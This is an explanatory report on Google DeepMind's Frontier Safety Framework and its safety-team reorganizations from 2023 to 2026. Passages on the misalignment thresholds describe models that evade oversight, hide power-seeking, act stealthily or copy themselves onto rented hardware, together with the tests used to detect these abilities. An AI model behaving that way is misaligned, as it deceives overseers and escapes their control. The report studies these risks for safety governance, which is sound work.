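# Google DeepMind's safety reorganizations and its Frontier Safety Framework, 2023 to 2026

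## The framework and the groups that carry it out

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence division. It builds the Gemini models, which power Google's chatbot and many of its other products. In May 2024 it first published the Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for detecting and limiting severe risks from its most capable models, which it calls "frontier models". The framework covers the risks that a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or major cyber attacks, manipulate people on a large scale, speed up AI research, or slip out of human control. Google deals with more ordinary harms under separate policies.

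Google has issued four versions of the framework so far. Over roughly the same years, it has merged and moved the groups that test its models and do its safety research, and changed their leaders. To judge whether any change in the rules followed a change in the people or structure behind them, a reader needs to know what the rules require and which group does each part of the work.

### Why a company writes rules for itself

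Before release, outsiders can test a model only if the developer gives them access, so the company does most pre-launch checks itself. Setting danger thresholds early lets staff debate how much help with a bioweapon is too much before they have a finished product and a launch date to defend.

According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish policies of this kind. Four more joined later, and twelve had published policies by December 2025. California law now requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it.

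The obvious weakness is that one company writes the rules, runs the tests and judges the results. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, an AI governance research group, mostly welcomes the latest version but criticizes Google for not specifying when outside experts would take part or what information they would get.

### The thresholds

The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1. It centers on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels of ability at which a model without protective measures may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google's staff trace the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then look for the smallest set of abilities the model would need. Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) are lower thresholds for risks of significant but not severe harm. Google responds to these in the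 same general way, in proportion to the smaller risk.

| Domain | Threshold | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear (CBRN) | TCL | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant harm | None set |
| CBRN | CCL, uplift level 1 | Help the same actors enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ |
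| Cyber | CCL, uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | CCL, level 1 (exploratory) | Change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings, with severe harm a reasonable result | Level 2+ |
| Machine learning research and misalignment | TCL, stealth and situational awareness | Understand its own situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | None set |
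| Machine learning research and misalignment | CCL, acceleration level 1 | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates (through use that has already happened) | Level 3 |
| Machine learning research and misalignment | CCL, automation level 1 | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | Level 4 |

The two CBRN thresholds differ in little more than the words "significant" and "severe". Someone at Google has to decide for each model where one ends and the other begins, and the GovAI reviewer reasonably objects that Google does not explain where that boundary is.

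### One model's path

Suppose Google has just trained Heron, an invented model stronger than any it has released. The steps in this example are those of version 3.1 of the framework.

Before Heron's first outside release, testers carry out what Google calls a critical capability assessment to determine how close the model is to each threshold. They mainly use early warning evaluations, each of which tests for a specific dangerous ability. They run these tests with extra computing power and supporting software, since a real attacker would add both.

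Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) illustrates this for hacking, though the team was then working under version 3.0. Staff studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyber attacks of the previous fifteen years and split each into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attackers' final aims. For each attack, they asked one or two specialists what every stage had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. They used these estimates to interpret the test results. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older test set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from end to end.

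That result put Gemini 3 Pro past the alert threshold for cyber attacks but short of the CCL. Google sets an alert threshold somewhat below a CCL to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. A TCL, by contrast, marks a lesser danger that already needs handling. Suppose Heron also passes the alert threshold but not the CCL.

Crossing the marker sets off a response plan. Specialists inside the company, and outside it "as needed", judge how far Heron still is from the CCL and what risk it poses. In most cases Google then applies protective measures, but if the risk remains acceptable and the CCL still looks distant, the plan may consist of moving the alert threshold. This is sensible where the first marker was too cautious. It also means that the people who respond to an alert can change the threshold that triggers it, so it matters who they are and whom they report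 to.

Some months later Google trains Heron further. Staff run a lighter check to see whether the new version has gained enough capability to undermine the earlier verdict, and if it has, they repeat the full assessment. This time the testers cannot rule out that Heron has reached the cyber CCL. Google says in the Gemini 3 Pro report that it labels such a model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and, as a precaution, protects it accordingly.

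Something close to this happened in October 2026. According to Google's safety report, quoted in Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company could not rule out that its new model, without protections, was approaching the cyber CCL, the CBRN CCL for biological information, and the stealth and situational awareness TCL.

### Guarding the weights and guarding the use

Heron now needs two kinds of protection. Security mitigations stop people from stealing the model's weights or tampering with them. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and remove the safeguards Google trained into it. Deployment mitigations limit what people can do with Heron while Google is running it. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring conversations, patching the tricks users find for getting round refusals, verifying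 who users are, and suspending accounts. Heron needs both because deployment mitigations can't control a stolen copy, and a paying customer could talk the model into writing an attack without stealing anything.

Google grades its protection of model weights using security levels borrowed from RAND, an American policy research organisation. It adopts the goals of each RAND level but does not commit to the specific measures RAND lists. Google added a level 2+, which combines RAND's level 2 with defences against insiders and well-funded non-state groups, such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. At level 3 Google may add controls that prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone, and at level 4 it may isolate the weights and further harden its data centres.

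Google recommends only level 2+ security for a model that could greatly help a cyber attack, though it concedes that well-resourced states might want such a model. It argues that defenders can automate too, that society can adapt after a theft, and that the harm to innovation from stricter security would outweigh its benefits. Google can accept a lower level if Heron's security matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if Google judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

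Deployment mitigations have no such scale. Staff build a set of safeguards, attack them, improve them, and then write a residual risk assessment, which estimates the danger that remains. They may consider how well the safeguards held, how many people will have access, how often anyone has attempted this kind of misuse, and what rival models already offer. The last factor is contestable. If a competitor's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing Heron probably adds little danger, and Google may count that in favour of release. But if every company reasons this way, the most careless one sets the standard for all. Google partly acknowledges this problem when it writes that some of its measures protect society only if the whole industry adopts them.

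Because Heron may have reached a CCL and not just a TCL, the staff must add a safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that the remaining severe risk is acceptable. The file then goes to what Google calls "the appropriate governance function", which decides whether to accept the risk. Google can release Heron only after that decision. Google may skip the capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the same function finds the remaining risk acceptable. After launch, staff keep watching for incidents, and any material change to the safety case goes back for review.

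If Heron reaches a misuse CCL, Google can still train it further or use it internally, provided the security is adequate. Google reviews deployment mitigations only for outside release. For the machine learning research thresholds, it extends that review to high-risk uses inside the company, such as having the model build security infrastructure, because the danger may come from Google's own use.

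Limiting who can use a model, and how much access they get, can itself be a safeguard. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) describes a staged release in which vetted cyber defenders receive a version without cyber guardrails, while developers and the public wait for Google to strengthen the protections.

### Who does the work

Nearly every step of this process involves judgement, and Google admits that its assessments involve "some level of subjective analysis". Five kinds of group make these judgements or act on them.

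Google DeepMind's AGI safety team studies the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. These risks include misalignment, where a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Such research gives the framework many of its methods. Google (2025) introduced the paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in April of that year, and version 3.1 of the framework refers readers to it for detail on safeguards against both misuse and misalignment. Researchers also devise tests, including a set published in 2025 that Google used on Gemini 3 Pro. The model solved three of eleven challenges on understanding its own situation and one of four on acting unnoticed. If Google cut such a team off from models in training, the misalignment rules would probably suffer first, since few other people could judge whether a stealth test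 is meaningful.

Responsibility staff do much of the checking on actual products. The AI responsibility team has about 90 people under Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice-president for responsibility. It assesses the risks of Gemini, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, according to Darth Sahara's 2026 report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*. The team's place in the company matters because its findings can delay a launch. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google DeepMind helped found, advises companies to separate the people who assess models from those who develop them, to keep assessments objective.

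Testers who work far from the developers, though, may hear about a new model late or get less access to it, and a new reporting line brings a new boss with other priorities. In August 2026, Google planned to put this team under Global Affairs, which handles its public policy and lobbying. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that staff feared the team would have less independence and be less able to spot dangers in new models.

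Security engineers protect the model weights. They rely heavily on infrastructure that Google maintains for the whole company and regularly tests with simulated break-ins. A reorganization inside Google DeepMind might therefore barely affect this part of the framework, unless it removed the specialists who know which models need the stricter security levels.

Trust and Safety is Google's name for its company-wide work against abuse of its products. Version 3.1 of the framework does not mention it, but lists account moderation and monitoring after launch among its safeguards, and both are typical Trust and Safety tasks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on both. This work can also affect testing, since staff may have to reopen a safety case after reports of real misuse.

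Internal councils sit above these groups. Google DeepMind's web page *Responsibility & Safety* describes two, as they stood before the changes of summer 2026. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. Its co-chairs were Helen King and the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from future systems. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it also recommends safety measures.

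A Google DeepMind job advertisement, *AGI Safety Manager*, assigned the running of the AGI Safety Council to a team named Responsible Development & Innovation. Google could therefore change how a council works without changing its members, by moving the staff who prepare its business. Version 3.1 of the framework does not specify whether either council is the "appropriate governance function" that accepts Heron's risk.

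### Coming after and being caused by

This report covers structural changes, which alter where a safety or responsibility group sits, whom it reports to or which groups it contains, and leadership changes, which alter who heads such a group or the unit it belongs to.

The four versions of the Frontier Safety Framework are dated 17 May 2024, 4 February 2025, 22 September 2025 and 17 April 2026, seven to nine months apart. Google reorganises so often that almost any date falls shortly after a reorganisation, so the timing of a new version is weak evidence that a reorganisation led to it.

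Google also has reasons to revise the framework that are unrelated to reorganisations. It has committed to a review at least once a year, and a new law, a model approaching a threshold or a better idea from a competitor could also prompt changes. A revision can itself lead to a reorganisation, if a new rule creates work and the company hires or regroups people to do it. Because a framework like this presumably takes months to draft and approve, a reorganisation six months before publication is more likely to have caused a revision than one two weeks before.

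Evidence that a reorganization caused a change in the framework would have to be more specific. It would help if the new head or newly arrived team had written or signed the new version, and if the changes fell within that group's own work. A change to the misalignment rules shortly after a new leader took over misalignment research would be suggestive, but a change to the security levels at the same time would not. A statement from somebody involved would be the best evidence. Unchanged rules are relevant too. If Google moved a large testing group without changing the testing rules, the move may still have altered how staff apply them, and a comparison of the published texts would miss it.

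## 2023 to April 2024: the Google Brain merger and a new safety organization

Between April 2023 and April 2024, before publishing its Frontier Safety Framework, Google reorganized its safety and responsibility staff four times. It merged DeepMind with the Google Brain research team, broke up an ethics review team, put its AI safety researchers under a new head, and moved another ethics group into Google DeepMind. Several of these groups had very similar names.

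### Before the merger

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, had its own ethics and safety teams and kept some distance from Google. An old DeepMind web page, *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*, listed "our colleagues at Google" and OpenAI among the other research labs the company's safety team worked with.

Two of DeepMind's teams did most of the technical work on AGI safety. The Alignment Team looked for ways to stop an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. It ran many small projects and judged them largely by argument. The Scalable Alignment Team had fewer projects and tried the most promising ideas on the strongest models available, according to the teams' job notice, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*. One of its ideas was debate, in which two AI agents compete to give evidence for and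 against an answer while a person judges. A person who could not check a long chain of reasoning alone might still see an error once the opposing agent pointed it out.

Six weeks before the merger, Krakovna and Shah (2023) listed the leaders of three DeepMind teams in *DeepMind alignment team's strategy*. Geoffrey Irving led Scalable Alignment, Rohin Shah led Alignment, and Allan Dafoe led Strategy & Governance. Shah's and Dafoe's teams were already working on capability evaluations, on which the Frontier Safety Framework now depends. The accident Krakovna and Shah most feared was one in which a system learns the wrong goals in training, seeks power, and hides what it is doing, and the people in charge fail to notice in time. The framework's thresholds for stealth and situational awareness now address much the same worry. In March 2023, however, this was only the team's view, and Krakovna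 and Shah noted that DeepMind had not officially endorsed it.

Google had two ethics groups outside DeepMind. The Responsible AI teams belonged to Google Research, the company's general research division. In February 2021, Google put them under one executive, Marian Croak, who reported to the head of research, Jeff Dean (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). Google Brain, which worked on large AI models, was also part of Google Research, so Dean oversaw both the people who built models there and the people who studied the harm models could do.

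The Responsible Innovation team, a separate group, reviewed Google's projects and products against the company's AI Principles, its published ethical rules. Jen Gennai helped write the principles in 2017 and founded the team a year later. According to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, she staffed it with specialists in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice.

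### The merger of April 2023

On 20 April 2023 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, its parent company, merged Brain and DeepMind into one unit called Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind, took charge of it. Both men gave speed as the main reason. Pichai (2023), in *Google DeepMind: Bringing together two world-class AI teams*, expected the new unit to "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" and to make more capable systems safer. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as an attempt to keep up with competitors, especially OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had been a huge success.

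Google's Responsible AI teams stayed in Google Research when the model builders left. Google Research now reported to James Manyika, the senior vice-president for technology and society, while Brain's staff reported to Hassabis. Dean became chief scientist to both units, but two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that he would no longer manage large teams. Separating the Responsible AI teams from the model builders looks like a poor arrangement, since their job was to study models, and Pichai undid it a year later.

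DeepMind's own safety researchers remained under Hassabis, but they now worked in an organization that had to deliver Google's products. Alba and Love wrote that people inside Google had typically thought of DeepMind as a group working on ideas that might have no direct use in those products. Google DeepMind's first big project was a series of models that became Gemini.

In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, his memo to staff, Hassabis (2023) promised to build general AI "safely and responsibly" and said the unit needed to work faster and simplify how it made decisions. He named a head of product and the research leaders, and announced a new Scientific Board, led by Koray Kavukcuoglu, to oversee the direction of research. He named no safety team or post. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, appears in the memo only as one of five people who would choose the board's members.

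In the forum thread *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, one commenter asked whether the merger would neuter DeepMind's safety team, or divert it from preventing catastrophes to making chatbots say nice things. Another thought Hassabis wrote as if he had no choice. Both were guessing without inside knowledge, but the question about the safety team was a good one.

The team appears to have survived the merger and grown. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, reported that it expanded by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the part of 2024 they covered. DeepMind's internal review also continued after the merger. In June 2023 Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, told TNW (*Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety*, 2023) about a committee of researchers, ethicists, engineers, and security and policy staff. It met regularly to discuss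 how to widen the benefits of the work, what research to change, and which projects needed outside advice. This was probably what Google DeepMind now calls the Responsibility and Safety Council.

Neither fact shows how much influence these people had. A safety team can double in size without gaining the power to delay a launch, and Ibrahim did not say whether the committee could stop a project.

### Bard and the breakup of Responsible Innovation

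The merger came one day after Bloomberg published an account of how Google's ethics staff had fared in the race against ChatGPT. Insurance Journal reprinted it as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Google had asked employees to test its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, shortly before the public launch in March 2023. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said its scuba advice could kill. Google released Bard anyway, and 18 current and former workers told Bloomberg that the company was giving its ethical commitments less priority.

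The pressure had begun in December 2022, when Google's leaders declared a "code red" a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That same month, Gennai told the Responsible Innovation group that it might have to accept compromises, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Google workers question ethics of Bard chatbot*. Digital Trends, summarizing Bloomberg's account, wrote that Gennai overruled a risk review of Bard in March 2023. Ethics staff also said that managers had told them not to obstruct generative AI tools or try to kill the projects. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except in sensitive areas such as biometrics.

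Meredith Whittaker, a former Google manager who became president of the Signal Foundation, told Bloomberg that "AI ethics has taken a back seat." Google replied that ethics remained a top priority.

Most of this comes from one Bloomberg investigation that relied heavily on unnamed staff, and later articles repeat it without adding evidence. However, Bloomberg had screenshots of the internal discussion, and Google's decision to launch is on record. Bard's failings were ordinary product failings, far less serious than the severe risks that Google's framework covers. The episode is still relevant to the framework, which also relies on internal reviewers. If managers could overrule reviewers or treat their work as optional in 2023, a written rule would help only if it specified who makes the final decision.

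Nine months after the Bloomberg story, Google broke up the Responsible Innovation team. Gennai and Sara Tangdall, another influential member, left in January 2024. *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* (Chen, 2024) reported that about 90% of the remaining staff moved to Google's Trust and Safety group, while 10% stayed. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, Trust and Safety was part of Global Affairs at the time, and the transfer left employees doubting whether Google could keep its promise to develop AI responsibly.

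Google's spokesman argued that the change would strengthen and extend the reviewers' work and bring them closer to an established safety operation, but he declined to explain how the company would handle the team's project reviews from then on. *Google Restructures Its Principal AI Ethics Group* reports his response and adds that the team had until then been fairly stable in a company that reorganizes constantly. These accounts all rely on one WIRED report, so their agreement adds little evidence for the 90% figure.

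Google's argument has some merit, because Trust and Safety has the staff and authority to act on products across the company, which a small review team lacks. Gennai had also worked there before she founded her group. But reviewing whether Google should build something is a different job from moderating abuse of it, and the spokesman did not say who would continue those reviews. The move also put ethics reviewers in the part of Google that handles lobbying, as Google planned to do again in 2026 with the AI responsibility team.

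### Irving leaves and Dragan arrives

By then Irving, DeepMind's best-known AGI safety researcher, had left to become a research director at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. He left in December 2023 and started at the institute in April 2024, according to *Reflections on AISI*, his later account of the job. The institute announced his appointment on 5 February 2024, when its chair, Hogarth (2024), described Scalable Alignment as Google DeepMind's "AGI-focused safety team" in *AI Safety Institute*.

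Irving gave his reasons in *Why I joined AISI* under the heading "Coordination is important and under-resourced", a milder explanation for his departure than a protest against the direction Google had taken. He later wrote that, when he left, he still believed most of the safety research he cared about fitted best inside an AI company, and that he was giving up that research to advise on policy. He has since called that belief "a bad take". He did have doubts about what companies can manage, and concluded in TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* that even labs that want to put safety ahead of economic pressure "are not in a position where that's easy to do".

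In his first few days at the institute, he recalled, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul commitments of May 2024. The former head of a Google DeepMind safety team therefore contributed to the commitments that made frameworks like Google's an industry norm.

On 21 February 2024, two weeks after the institute's announcement, TechCrunch reported that Google DeepMind had formed an organization called AI Safety and Alignment. Wiggers (2024) wrote in *Google DeepMind announces AI Safety and Alignment* that it included a new team for AGI safety alongside existing safety teams. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley computer science professor who had worked at the self-driving car company Waymo, became the organization's head and kept her university post.

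Her organization was responsible for preparing for AGI. It also had to build safeguards into current and future Gemini models, starting with preventing bad medical advice, protecting children, and avoiding the worsening of bias and injustice, according to Innovation Village, a technology news site. The product work was urgent, since Wiggers opened his report by noting that Gemini would write deceptive content about the coming US presidential election when given the right prompt. Google did not say how many people it would hire. Having one leader for both jobs helps because methods that work on Gemini can inform AGI research, and the researchers get access to real models. The risk is that daily complaints about the current chatbot could keep delaying the AGI work.

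By later in 2024, the AGI team was mostly a merger of old DeepMind groups under a new executive. A later hiring post, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, says the team evolved from the Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams. Wiggers's account of a new team beside existing ones is compatible with that if Google had not yet combined them in February. Dragan's wider organization also contained Gemini Safety, which trained the current models to behave safely, and Voices of All in Alignment, which worked on aligning models with people who hold different values.

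The AGI team had two parts. AGI Alignment continued the research on supervising powerful AI systems and understanding their internal workings. Frontier Safety tested for dangerous capabilities and worked on the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google published twelve weeks after the February announcement. Shah and colleagues were pleased that their "small team" had led Google's strategy on the subject.

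The February reorganization is the most plausible structural influence on the first framework, because it covered the group that did the work and came early enough for a new head to have mattered. Dragan may have helped to get the framework approved, but the ideas in it came from research that predated the new organization. Shah's and Dafoe's teams had capability evaluations under way in March 2023, and Google DeepMind researchers and outside colleagues set out the principles for them later that year in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Google DeepMind then ran such tests on Gemini 1.0.

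The table gives the leaders of this work, with the date at which a document or announcement places them there.

| Date | Group | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Scalable Alignment | Geoffrey Irving, who left in December 2023 |
| March 2023 | Alignment | Rohin Shah |
| March 2023 | Strategy & Governance | Allan Dafoe |
| February 2024 | AI Safety and Alignment, the whole organization | Anca Dragan |
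| October 2024 | AGI Safety & Alignment, the AGI team within it | Dragan, Shah, Dafoe and Dave Orr, with Shane Legg as executive sponsor |

The last row dates from five months after the first framework, so it is only a rough guide to who was in charge in May 2024. Shah and Dafoe both led relevant teams before the merger and helped lead the combined team afterwards. Legg's position is less clear. His title, "executive sponsor", usually means a senior person who backs a team and argues for it higher up without managing it day to day. He also led the AGI Safety Council by April 2025. Neither role made him head of AGI safety in the sense that Dragan was head of her organization, and he had no safety title in the 2023 memo.

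### Pichai's note of April 2024

On 18 April 2024, almost exactly a year after the merger, Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that all the Google Research teams building AI models would join Google DeepMind. The Responsible AI teams would move with them, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google Research would concentrate on computing systems, the foundations of machine learning, and applied science. The 2023 merger had separated the people who made models from the ethics researchers who studied them, and this reorganization reunited them.

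He added that Google had recently moved "other responsibility teams" into Trust and Safety, where it was spending more on testing AI. He did not name these teams, but they presumably included the Responsible Innovation staff who had moved there in January. He argued that the two moves would clarify who was responsible at each stage and help the people working on models and products learn from each other. He also promised standard requirements for launching AI features and more "red team" testing, in which staff attack a product to find its weak points.

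Pichai had moved the Responsible AI teams closer to the model builders and the product testers further away, and he claimed the same benefit for both moves. The two can be consistent, because researchers who want to change how a model behaves need to be there while it is in training, whereas people who check finished products gain from working in a central office that applies the same standard to Search, Gmail and everything else. But the Responsible AI teams now shared a chief executive with the people whose work they might criticize, and the central testers depended on Google DeepMind to tell them what was coming. Pichai said the whole reorganization was meant to "simplify decisions" and speed up work, and he did not discuss what Google would do if a responsibility team wanted to slow something down.

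Pichai wrote at the end of the note that Google was "a business" and that employees should not use it to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". He was writing about conduct at work, and he said in the same passage that he wanted to preserve open discussion. But the passage may have worried some staff, and ethics staff who had heard in 2023 that they should not get in the way of new AI tools could reasonably wonder which objections counted as disruptive.

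Press coverage made the move sound larger for AI safety than it was. UKTN, a British technology site, described Responsible AI as Google's "AI safety team" in *Google to merge Responsible AI with DeepMind team* (2024). The researchers working on AGI risks had been inside DeepMind all along, and Dragan already led them. In April, Google DeepMind gained a second tradition of work on harm, from researchers who had until then belonged to another division with its own head.

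UKTN also cited a Politico report that Google DeepMind was the only major AI lab that had let the UK institute test its models before release, although nine companies had agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to work with governments on such testing. Outside testers offer some protection against the weaknesses of internal review because Google can't reassign them.

Version 1.0 of the framework came out four weeks after Pichai's note, so the Responsible AI teams arrived too late to shape much of it, unless they had been working with the Frontier Safety group before they moved.

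## May 2024: the first Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, six pages long excluding acknowledgements, on 17 May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called it exploratory and expected it to change significantly. They thought the models of the day could not yet pose the risks it covered, and they aimed to have the whole framework working by early 2025.

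The first version dealt with misuse, meaning harm that people do with a model. Google left misalignment for later versions.

### Seven thresholds in four domains

Google started with the four domains where it expected future models to pose the most severe risks: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development (R&D). It defined seven Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) across them.

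| Domain | CCL | What the model can do | Why Google worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy level 1 | Acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware | A shortage of resources would no longer limit the scale of misuse |
| Biosecurity | Bio amateur enablement level 1 | Significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats | Lack of knowledge now keeps many such threats out of amateurs' reach |
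| Biosecurity | Bio expert enablement level 1 | Significantly help someone with a PhD or more develop new threats that could cause a high-severity incident | A very small number of agents could do exceptional harm |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber autonomy level 1 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on organizations with limited security | Attacks would become much cheaper and more numerous |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber enablement level 1 | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, for example on critical national infrastructure | Such attacks now take a lot of expertise and effort |
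| Machine learning R&D | Level 1 | Significantly speed up AI research at a leading lab, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Malicious actors could use the model to develop advanced AI of their own |
| Machine learning R&D | Level 2 | Fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labor | Anyone with enough computing power could soon reach abilities beyond the other CCLs |

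Google defined the autonomy domain as the misuse of models that can act for long periods and use tools in many fields, rather than as models escaping human control. A criminal group could tell such a model to earn money, rent servers and start more copies of itself, and could then run as many copies as it could pay for.

For machine learning R&D level 2, Google warned of "hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities", meaning growth whose rate keeps rising. Better AI would do better AI research, which would produce still better AI sooner.

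Only one of the seven thresholds contains a number, the threefold speed-up in machine learning R&D level 1, and Google offered it only as an example. The others depend on words like "significantly" and "severe". The framework left open which score on which test would show that a model was close to a threshold, and Google promised to define early warning evaluations for that purpose.

### When to test

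Google wrote that it was "aiming" to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. Fine-tuning is further training after a model's main training. Effective compute is a single measure that combines a model's size, training data, computing power and improvements in algorithms. A training method that is twice as efficient doubles effective compute without any extra chips.

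Google estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. This fits the common practice of increasing training data in proportion to model size, since multiplying each by 2.45 gives a combined rise of about sixfold.

The time between tests depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows *g*-fold a year, a sixfold rise takes 12 × ln 6 / ln *g* months. Google gave no growth rate, but a sixfold rise would take about eight months at 15-fold annual growth and more than fifteen months at fourfold growth.

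In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic had promised a check at every fourfold rise and OpenAI at every twofold rise. With 15-fold annual growth, Anthropic would test about every six months and OpenAI about every three. Mowshowitz thought Google's interval was "at best pushing it". He also doubted that OpenAI would keep to its own, which by outside estimates could mean as many as eight rounds of testing between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

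The three-month rule makes Google's schedule stricter than the sixfold rule alone would. A model that Google keeps fine-tuning would be due for testing four times a year, no matter how slowly effective compute grew. The sixfold rule matters more for a new model that is much larger than the last one tested.

Google also planned a safety buffer, setting each early warning evaluation to raise the alarm while a model was still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning away from the CCL. For example, if a model would reach a CCL at 600 units of effective compute, the alarm must go off by 100 units. A model tested at 99 units might not trigger it, and Google would test again at 594 units. Google would then catch the model before it reached the CCL, but in this worst case it would have almost no time to prepare safeguards.

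If a model triggered an early warning before the safeguards were ready, Google would put further deployment or development on hold, "or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise early warning evaluation. The second option would let Google continue while it built a better test, so the commitment is weaker than the promise to halt that Mowshowitz took it to be.

The schedule assumes that dangerous abilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute. If an ability appears suddenly between 99 and 594 units, the buffer fails. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's own researchers had warned in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) that some abilities emerge only at larger scale, which makes it hard to predict a big model's behavior from smaller ones.

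### Protecting the weights and limiting use

Google drew up separate scales of security and deployment mitigations for models that triggered an early warning. The security scale had five levels.

| Level | What Google would do | Approximate RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Use ordinary industry controls such as multi-factor authentication and basic access limits | None given |
| 1: Controlled access | Lock down stored copies, separate development models from those in products, and keep records of each model's origin that nobody can forge | 3 |
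| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Stop anyone outside the core research team from reaching raw weights alone, except for business need | 3 to 4 |
| 3: High-trust developer environments | Let developers open models only on hardened workstations that resist tampering and log what they do | 4 |
| 4: Advanced protection | Keep the weights out of human reach in general, on dedicated hardware that protects data even while processing it | 5 |

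The current framework uses RAND's own level numbers, but this table does not, so level 2 here is stricter than level 2+ in version 3.1.

The deployment scale ran from 0 to 3. Level 0 called for training a model to behave safely and filtering out general misuse. Level 1 called for aiming the industry's usual safeguards at the specific dangerous ability and having a red team attack them periodically. Level 2 required staff to write a safety case that set a target, such as a maximum number of incidents, and allowed release only after a red team had shown that the safeguards met it. It also called for some protection against misuse inside the company, such as automated monitoring of large internal uses.

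Level 3 requires high confidence that nobody can access the dangerous ability. Google admitted that the technical means of doing this were "an open research problem". If a CCL had required level 3, Google could not have released a model at that threshold until the problem was solved.

No CCL required it, though, because Google had not assigned mitigation levels to the CCLs. Despite the shared numbering, a "level 1" CCL did not correspond to level 1 security or level 1 deployment safeguards. Google would write a response plan once a model triggered an early warning, and it promised to match the levels to the CCLs when it understood the risks better.

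Google's list of unfinished work also included better ways to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, forecasts of when models would reach each CCL, and possibly higher CCLs. Google might also add chemical, radiological and nuclear risks to the framework, since its existing tests already covered them. It was "exploring" when to alert outside bodies and how to involve independent experts. Google did not name any person or committee who would approve a response plan or decide that a model's remaining risk was acceptable.

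### Where the text came from

Much of this thinking was at least a year old. In a May 2023 paper, Shevlane and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, argued that developers should test for extreme risks and write internal policies on how to respond to the results. Eight of the paper's ten Google DeepMind authors appear in the acknowledgements of version 1.0. Lewis Ho and Sebastian Farquhar helped develop the framework, and Allan Dafoe helped lead the work.

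The paper listed nine dangerous capabilities, and four closely match version 1.0's domains: cyber-offense, weapons acquisition, AI development and self-proliferation. Self-proliferation included a model earning money, buying cloud computing and running many other AI systems, which is nearly Autonomy level 1. The paper also recommended studying weaker models for early warning signs before training a stronger one, and delaying or pausing training if the results were bad enough.

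Google left out other parts of the paper. Version 1.0 had no domains for deception, persuasion, political strategy or situational awareness. It also omitted two ideas from Shevlane and colleagues, who wanted tests of a model's propensity to do harm as well as its ability, and suggested that internal evaluators could be independent of the teams building the model and report directly to the company's leaders. The second idea would have protected Google's testers from some of the effects of a reorganization.

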